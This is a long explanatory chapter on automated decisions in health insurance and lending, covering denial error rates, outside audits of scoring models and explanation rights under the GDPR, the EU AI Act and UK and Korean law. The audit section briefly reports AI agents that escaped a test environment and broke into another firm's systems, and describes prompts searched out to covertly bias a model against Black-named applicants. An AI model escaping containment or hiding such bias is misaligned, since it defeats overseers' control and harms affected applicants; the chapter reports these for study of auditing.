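After the September rulings, the court had still not approved the case as a class action or decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors. Because the patients can claim overpaid premiums, the case could end without anyone learning how many denials were wrong. In a similar suit in Kentucky, the *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the insurer Humana of using the same tool in place of doctors.

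### Why 90 percent is not the error rate

The complaint against UnitedHealth says that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, a figure many people have repeated. The complaint bases it on an allegation that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

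Even if the figure is right, it covers only denials that somebody appealed. According to the complaint, about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all the unchecked denials were correct, to 99.98 percent, if they were all wrong.

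The 0.2 percent has a problem of its own. It comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. Better figures are available from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denied requests for advance approval, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7 percent of the denials appealed. For 1,000 denials, this gives:

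| What happened | Number of denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and at least partly overturned | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, between 9.3 and 97.8 percent of all denials were wrong. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make unappealed denials more likely to be right. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

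An auditor could narrow the range by having independent doctors review a sample of the unappealed denials, as long as the sample is random. If they judged 30 percent of the sample wrong, the overall estimate would be about 36 percent. The Senate investigators found that in December 2022 UnitedHealthcare had a working group on using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and win. An insurer that avoided only those denials would lower its reversal rate without treating other patients any better.

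A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent records that the first reviewer never had, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth a hearing.

Finally, a wrong denial is different from a wrong prediction. nH Predict estimates days of care, so a test of its accuracy would compare its estimates with the days patients needed. The days they stayed are a poor measure of need. If Walter goes home on day 17 because payment stops that day, the prediction looks perfect. A company that enforced a 1 percent target would make its own tool appear accurate.

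### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

The insurer Cigna faced a simpler accusation in March 2023, when ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx. The software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor, who can sign off on denials in batches. According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

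Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. Patients may get a bill, but Cigna said they don't lose care, since the review takes place after treatment.

The average time is strong evidence that the doctors did not read patients' records, since nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a fixed rule can correctly reject a test that never suits a particular diagnosis. Cigna's point that the software is simple doesn't address the complaint about the doctors, because the signature implies that a doctor considered the case. A lawsuit over PxDx, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, continues in California. Under a *Minute Order* (2026), the patients' request to make it a class action was due on October 15, 2026, and Cigna's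 response is due on December 23.

### When review works

Human review may still be useful. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, AI rated mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read nearly every scan without AI. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening caught about 81 percent of cancers with AI and 74 percent without it, with a similar rate of false alarms. The radiologists were specialists who could see the full image and overrule the software. The trial measured how the radiologists and software performed together, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

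Explanations can help too, if checking them is easier than redoing the work. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and others had people solve mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the error easy to see, people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did without explanations. A heat map on an X-ray isn't easy to check in this way, because a doctor still has to work out whether the highlighted area matters. A note to Pruitt's underwriter that Pruitt's utilization figure relies on a $2,000 limit from one card issuer would come much closer, because a single card statement would be enough to confirm or correct the limit.

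Insurance appeals are also a form of human review, and most of them change the original decision. The person deciding an appeal can reverse the denial and often has documents that the first reviewer lacked. Similarly, an underwriter with twenty minutes and permission to contact applicants could ask Pruitt for her latest card statement, discover that the credit bureau's figure for her limit was out of date, and run the score again, which would get her the loan. Replaying the original decision would not have revealed the error, because the correct limit was never in the lender's files. The lender should save the statement along with both scores, so that anyone who later reviews the approval can see why the underwriter overrode the first recommendation.

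## How outside auditors test a system they cannot fully see

Joan Pruitt's lender can open her file, rerun the model and ask the underwriter what happened. An outside auditor can check only the stages of the decision path that the lender or the law gives them access to.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the term *black-box* access when an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. *White-box* access covers the model's weights and internal calculations, and *grey-box* access covers some of them. *Outside-the-box* access means background material such as code, documentation and training data. Audits of lenders and hospitals also draw on past decisions and interviews, so a finer division suits them better:

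| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the stated policies and reasons meet the standard on paper | That the system in use follows them |
| Permission to submit test applications | Whether a chosen input changes the result | Which step changed it, or how real applicants fare |
| Records of real decisions and later outcomes | Whether groups fare differently, and whether predictions came true | What caused a difference |
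| Logs and interviews with staff | Which rules, versions and people took part | Why the model returned its score |
| The model, its code and its training data | How the software calculates features and scores, and what target it learned | What staff did with the score |

An auditor may have one kind of access to a system but not others. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a company using another firm's model may have the logs but not the model, while a regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with only inputs and outputs.

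### Documents without the finished model

Suppose the lender's published policy says it tells its language model to ignore an applicant's neighborhood. An auditor who reads the prompt can confirm that the instruction exists, but not that it works. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions in their mortgage test: to make fair decisions, to disregard neighborhood demographics, and to act as a fair-lending examiner. None consistently reduced the gap between neighborhoods, and some widened it.

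Confidential technical files have a similar weakness. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data, description of the training procedure or model design can lead to many different finished models. An auditor who has only these can spot warning signs but cannot determine how the deployed model behaves. Cen and Alur therefore consider the ability to query the finished model the minimum for a meaningful audit. Querying exposes relatively little about how the model works, and an auditor can reuse the same test when the lender replaces the model. But queries cannot show what the developers intended, which often matters in United States law.

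### A paired test with 1,000 applications

In a *paired test*, the auditor submits each application twice and changes one field. Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 applications, changing only the address, and 30 decisions change. The estimated rate is 3 percent, and the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000)

or about 2 to 4 percent. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, the address must have changed those 30 decisions. This is stronger evidence of influence than a comparison of real applicants, who differ in many ways at once. With a language model, the auditor should also submit identical pairs. If 25 in 1,000 of those change too, most of the 3 percent is random variation.

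The rate doesn't show whether the address puts any particular group at a disadvantage. Suppose the lender refused 24 of the 30 applicants only at the address in a minority neighborhood and 6 only at the other address. The refusal rate is then 1.8 percentage points higher for the minority neighborhood. If each of the 30 were equally likely to be refused at either address, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests.

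A rate of 3 percent can also understate how much the address matters for applicants near the cutoff. Most applicants may be so far from the cutoff that no address could change their result. If only 100 of the 1,000 were close enough for it to matter, the address decided the outcome for 30 of those 100.

The test also does not show which step caused the changes. The credit bureau may have matched fewer accounts to the new address, or the feature software may have looked up a different neighborhood default rate. A policy rule may exclude some postcodes, or the underwriter may have recognized the street. Any of these could produce the same 30 changes, and each needs a different remedy. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that queries do not let an auditor study a system's parts separately. With logs for both versions of an application, the auditor could find the first step at which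 they differ. With access to the model, the auditor could enter both sets of features directly and leave the underwriter out.

Casper and colleagues also note that a limited number of queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot rule out failures. If no decision had changed in 1,000 pairs, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 300 people in 100,000. The auditor would also have learned nothing about fields other than the address.

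### A model that passed

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran a paired test on Google's Gemma-3-12B, and the model passed. They gave it 1,500 pairs of artificial mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The two applicants received different decisions in 22 pairs. The model approved only the White-named applicant in 12 and only the Black-named applicant in 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

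They then measured the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two sets of names. They multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the middle layers while the model processed White-named applications it had previously approved. Almost all of these approvals became refusals. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect. This shows that the model holds information about race that can alter its decisions, although nothing in normal use would amplify that information 40 times.

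In another experiment, more relevant to a lender, a second language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without mentioning race. The most effective instruction produced approval rates of 37.6 percent for White-named applicants and 10.0 percent for Black-named ones. It included a direction to consider the applicant's name, so a careful reader might have caught it. The weakest of the other three searches produced a gap of only about 2 percentage points. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits of outputs are not enough. It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that the model passed with one prompt and that a lender that changes the prompt needs to repeat the test.

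### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues argued that deeper access allows much closer scrutiny, but they did not measure how much it helps with a given task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

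In one task, the networks estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the networks were reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

In another task, a dishonest company sometimes answered a query with the model's result for a different applicant. Networks given only yes-or-no decisions detected this no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. The audited models were small and artificial, so the figures may not carry over to a bank, but the contrast between the two tasks probably does. Queries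 may be enough to measure unequal treatment when a lender answers honestly, but not to detect false answers.

An auditor could try to prevent such cheating by applying as an ordinary customer. This is difficult in lending because an invented applicant has no credit file. The lender usually has to set up a special channel for the test, and then it knows which applications are tests.

Access that reveals little about a system can still save an auditor a lot of work. In one comparison from *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor needed 2,349 cases on average when the system returned only decisions and 708 when it returned raw scores. But a gap in scores is only a stand-in for a gap in decisions.

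### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the card's credit decisions, and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

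The Department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, and interviewed witnesses and people who had complained. It also obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. It then used regression to estimate whether women and men with the same credit characteristics got different results.

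The Department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or a side effect of a neutral policy. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

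The Department did criticize how the bank treated its customers. The entrepreneur said a customer service agent could not explain the difference in limits. Although the law required the bank to give reasons only for refusing credit, not for setting a low limit, the Department thought better explanations could have prevented much of the confusion. The bank had also made customers wait six months to appeal their terms. After the complaints became public, it dropped this rule and raised both wives' limits within days, which showed it could have reviewed terms sooner.

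The finding is credible but hard for outsiders to check. The report does not give the size of any remaining difference, list the characteristics held constant or explain how the Department identified applicants' sex. The method also treats credit history as a fair basis for comparison. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, wives will have less credit history, and the regression will attribute their lower limits to that history rather than to sex. The Department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

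Outcome data can support firmer conclusions in hospitals than in lending. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model could see which patients later developed sepsis, whatever score the model gave them, whereas a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Audits that reached the model and the rules

Two investigations published in 2025 show what auditors can learn with further access. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, can examine lenders from the inside. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that certain card issuers' scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners then built alternative models using the same type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as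 well. An auditor with only outcome data could have found the disparities but could not have shown that they were probably avoidable in part.

Other examiners looked at car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked whether their method for choosing the reasons in refusal notices was accurate, and the CFPB told them to test it. Its report does not name any of the lenders or give the size of the disparities.

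In the other case, Massachusetts identified particular steps in how the student lender Earnest made decisions. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the state's allegations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at the applicant's school, which penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that a separate rule automatically refused some people because of their immigration status. It also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and sent inaccurate refusal notices. No court ruled on the allegations, but Earnest agreed to stop using both the school default rate and the immigration rule.

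ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process at Earnest in which rules rejected some applicants early. An audit of the scoring model alone could have missed those rules.

### Secrecy and bought-in models

Companies often refuse access to protect trade secrets, an argument European courts have also had to weigh. The concern is sometimes justified. If Pruitt's lender used a logistic regression with ten features and returned exact probabilities, a competitor free to choose the feature values could calculate every weight from 11 well-chosen queries. But Verma and colleagues note that companies may also use secrecy to keep outside auditors away.

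Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors access without leaking the model. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. They could develop the tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Or they could work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

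The terms of such a visit affect what auditors can learn and report. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation at OpenAI in 2026, after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another firm's systems. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

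A lender that bought its model may have nothing to show an auditor. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises financial companies to negotiate audit rights before they sign a contract. These can include the right to examine the system while it is in use, bring in independent auditors, receive the vendor's test results and require changes if an audit finds a problem. If the vendor withholds its code, the buyer will probably still need enough information to show how inputs relate to outputs. These rights belong to the lender, so they help Pruitt only if the lender uses them or lets someone else do so.

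### Who pays the auditor, and what counts as passing

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited company hires, from third-party auditors it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and nonprofits. A hired auditor may see more but has a reason to keep the client happy, and the contract can limit what the auditor examines. Journalists and academics are more independent but usually have less access. Regulators can have both independence and access, though they may publish only a summary.

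In the United States, financial auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. Verma and colleagues find that AI auditing lacks comparable safeguards. They recommend that companies change external auditors periodically, and they point out that independent auditors have little legal protection if a company sues them.

Auditors also have no agreed standard for passing a system. In Tripathy and Buckmann's test, the two groups' approval rates differed by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the name changed the decision 22 times. The system would pass if the standard were equal approval rates, but not if a name must never change a decision.

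New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software, but Cen and Alur note that its rules do not specify whether the audit must cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. If a lending law had the same gap, a lender could pass an audit of its scoring model while still using a rule like Earnest's to reject applicants.

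## The right to an explanation outside the United States

Auditors work for regulators, courts or paying clients, and a refused applicant may never see their findings. In the European Union, an applicant can ask the company directly for an explanation. If Joan Pruitt had applied for her loan in Vienna, her rights would depend on how much of the decision was automated and who calculated the score.

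### Decisions that software makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement when they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

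Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask a company whether it made a decision of this kind about them. If it did, the company must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing means for them.

In Pruitt's case, an underwriter confirmed the refusal. If the underwriter read her credit report and weighed it, software did not decide alone, and Pruitt could not rely on Article 15(1)(h). She could still request her personal data, which would probably include the 81 percent utilization and the 18 percent risk. If the underwriter confirmed refusals without opening the files, Pruitt would have a good argument that both articles apply. The lender's log would not show which had happened, so the dispute could depend on review records that nobody made.

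Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not, because it mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information the GDPR requires about the logic of automated decisions is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since taken a position close to Selbst and Powles's in two cases about credit scores.

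### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to share the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers chose whom to lend to.

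In December 2023 the CJEU (2023) rejected that last argument. Article 22 applies to a decision that is produced by automated processing alone and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was plainly automatic, and its effects were significant because, as the referring German court had found, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

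The court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get the logic behind the score from either company. OQ would have no right to demand it from SCHUFA, and the bank could not supply it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied. The judges left it to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided one.

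The ruling does not define "strongly". Suppose Pruitt's lender buys a bureau score of 640 and uses it as one feature among thirty. A paired test that changed only the score would show how many of the lender's decisions depend on it. But the court set no percentage, so the lender and the bureau could look at the same results and disagree about which of them owes Pruitt the explanation.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

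The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, suggested very good credit. Dun & Bradstreet said its method had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

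Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so. It thought the company had told CK enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also give CK a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

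The judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), does not adopt that list. It starts from the word "meaningful". The Dutch version of the GDPR asks for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information and the Spanish for significant information, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is to help people exercise their right to contest automated decisions. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for a decision. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

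The word "actually" matters in CK's case because an account of a calculation that gave her good credit could not explain a refusal for bad credit. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two different results, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the unfavorable one.

### What the explanation has to contain

The court ruled that a company cannot just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Pruitt's lender therefore could not just send her its logistic regression weights. If it used boosted trees, a printout of every branch that her application followed would be worse. The company must still explain its model, even if the model is complex.

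The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different data. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that some lenders already produce. For example, Pruitt's lender might tell her that it would have approved her at 45 percent utilization. That alone would probably be too little, since it leaves out the missed payment and everything else the model used. An adequate reply might list the main data with their values, identify which ones raised her estimated risk, and add the 45 percent figure. It should arguably mention the 12 percent cutoff too, since it is part of the procedure that led to the refusal.

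Such a reply would also show her the $10,000 total for her card limits, which is out of date. The court pointed out that the right to check one's own data comes from a different part of Article 15. The GDPR separately lets people have mistakes corrected. Pruitt would do best to ask for the data and the explanation together.

The court left several technical problems open, including what a company should do when two features matter only in combination and whom it should compare the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov found that changing the comparison group can change the leading reason for about a third of refused applicants. A lender could therefore choose the reference applicant that produced the least awkward reason and still describe a calculation that it had "actually applied".

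### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The person should still learn something.

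The same procedure applies to other people's data. The expert's list of comparison scores would go first to the judge, who could release all, part or none of it. CK might therefore have to rely on the judge to find out whether the company's account of its scoring is true.

In Pruitt's case, a judge might examine the exact weights and every bin's boundaries, then let the lender keep them secret as long as it disclosed the main factors and their effect. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the exact weights would be more useful to a competitor than to her. But it requires a judge or official who can tell whether the lender's summary accurately describes the model. The Vienna court appointed an expert for that reason, and a small data protection authority may not have one.

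Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to alert its members to what the ruling meant for credit scoring.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, and the change is still pending. The current wording gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, while the new wording would state when companies may make them. At present, Pruitt could argue that automation was not necessary for her loan contract because an underwriter could have made the decision. The proposal would settle that dispute by letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have decided instead.

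The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. It would also let companies refuse or charge for access requests they can show are abusive, including requests people make for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who asks for an explanation to sue a bank might then have to argue about motives before getting one.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

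The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems as well as individual decisions. Most of the relevant duties apply to *high-risk* systems. The company that develops or sells a system is its *provider*, and a bank or hospital that uses it is a *deployer*.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, or it may be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body has to assess before sale. The full list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, also covers areas such as hiring and policing. For the fields in question here, the position is:

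| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score | Yes, Annex III |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not under the credit category |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes, Annex III |
| Managing claims on private health insurance | No |
| Deciding who qualifies for public health care | Yes, Annex III |
| Sorting emergency calls or prioritizing emergency patients | Yes, Annex III |
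| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes, as a regulated product |

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of systems that are and are not covered. A bureau's scoring system is covered even when another company, such as a bank or a phone operator, uses the score. A system that only monitors loans after the bank has granted them is not covered, nor is one that handles complaints about refusals.

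The list's treatment of insurance is harder to defend. If Walter Pruitt had private insurance in Europe, a tool that predicted his 17-day stay and helped the insurer stop paying would probably count as claims management and fall outside the list. The same tool would be high-risk if a public authority, or a company acting for one, used it to end a public benefit, even though the effect on Walter would be the same.

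The AI agent that held Pruitt's payment to the roofer would not be high-risk under the credit category because of the exception for fraud. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines limit the exception to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, so a lender cannot exempt a credit model by making it also look for fraud. Life and health insurance have no such exception. The Commission also counts a system as high-risk if it flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits, because a flag can delay or stop the benefit.

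Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* points out that having a human reviewer does not take a system off the AI Act's high-risk list. By contrast, a company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through meaningful human involvement. The AI Act does exempt some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. One of the Commission's examples is software that summarizes medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits, as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. That condition matters because an official who reads only the summary will not notice what it left out.

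### Logs, instructions and oversight

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after sale and in use. Reconstructing a decision about one person is not among these purposes, so a credit model's log could meet the requirement without containing everything needed to replay a decision, such as the exact features and model version behind Pruitt's 18 percent.

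Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them much longer. Six months is short, given how long it can take to find a pattern of unfair refusals.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where relevant, what the system can provide to help explain its output. This could be the most useful duty in the Act for a bank that buys its model, because the bank cannot explain what its vendor has not told it. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to the temptation to trust it too much,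 and being able to override or stop it. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A reviewer can have all of this and still follow wrong advice, as the experiments with clinicians showed.

### The new dates

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. Medical devices are in the later group, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms.

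These dates matter less for systems already in use. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. If Pruitt's lender still used version 7 of its model in 2029 with no significant change, it could argue that the Act does not apply to the model. Retraining a model on newer borrowers might count as a significant design change, and settling that question could be expensive.

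### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if two conditions are met (European Commission, *Article 86*). The deployer must have made a decision based on output from an Annex III system, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

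The right to an explanation under Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR because it applies even when software does not decide alone. Pruitt could use it even if her underwriter had studied the file for an hour. It applies only where European Union law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally still fall under the GDPR. It also covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86 when a doctor acts on a warning from sepsis software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

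The right may also have a gap, because it applies against a deployer that makes a decision. If a credit bureau runs the scoring system and a bank buys the score, the bank could deny using the system and the bureau could deny making the decision. The CJEU closed the equivalent gap in the GDPR with its SCHUFA ruling, and it might do the same here.

The 2026 regulation postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and has applied since August 2, 2026. People may not be able to use Article 86 yet, however, because Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections.

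A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not cover its credit model because the model is not yet legally high-risk. Pruitt could answer that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The lender could then fall back on Article 111. Its model was on the market before December 2027, so even if the model is high-risk today, the Act would apply to its users only after a significant change made on or after that date.

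The lender has the better argument on the wording, but Pruitt's best reply, and a fair one, would be about the purpose of the delay. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because standards and authorities were late, and a bank does not need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused her. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is also postponed, as is providers' duty to write the instructions that deployers would rely on. Until December 2027, a refused applicant may therefore not know there is anything to ask about, and the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

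### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Companies may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

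British ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. People still have the right to information about the logic behind an automated decision. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment when they interpret that right, but they don't have to follow it, so Pruitt could get a less detailed answer in London than in Vienna.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, including systems for loan screening and medical devices, whether or not the software decides alone. Under the Act, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind the result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. Companies that offer high-impact systems must have a plan for explaining the results and the main criteria, and for giving an overview of the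 training data.

The qualification about what is possible could weaken the right to an explanation considerably. A Korean company might say that a large neural network cannot be explained any further, whereas the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse. Enforcement is also light. The science ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring the order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

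| Law | What triggers it | What the person can learn | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Contest the decision, complain to the data protection authority or sue |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a decision with serious effects on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to the authority that supervises AI products |
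| United Kingdom's 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and its logic | Ask for human intervention, contest the decision, complain or sue |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A high-impact AI system | The main criteria and principles, as far as possible | Report the company to the ministry |

Korean borrowers have stronger rights under older laws. The country's privacy law lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse it. Its credit information law lets them ask for the main criteria and data behind an automated credit assessment, submit information in their favor, and request a correction and a new calculation.

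### Whether the right helps anyone

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents consumer organizations across Europe, argues that people who cannot see how a decision was made cannot judge whether it was justified, spot errors or discrimination, or challenge it. Ordinary mistakes are the strongest support for this argument. Only Pruitt knows that one of her cards has a $5,500 limit, and she will not mention it unless someone tells her that the limits mattered. CK's request exposed a contradiction that the phone company had no reason to look for.

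Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need, because it puts the work on individuals, most of whom have neither the time nor the expertise to use it. CK's case also supports their argument. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favor and the CJEU's judgment, after which the case went back to Vienna. The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would persist that long, and a company that knows this risks little by sending a poor explanation first.

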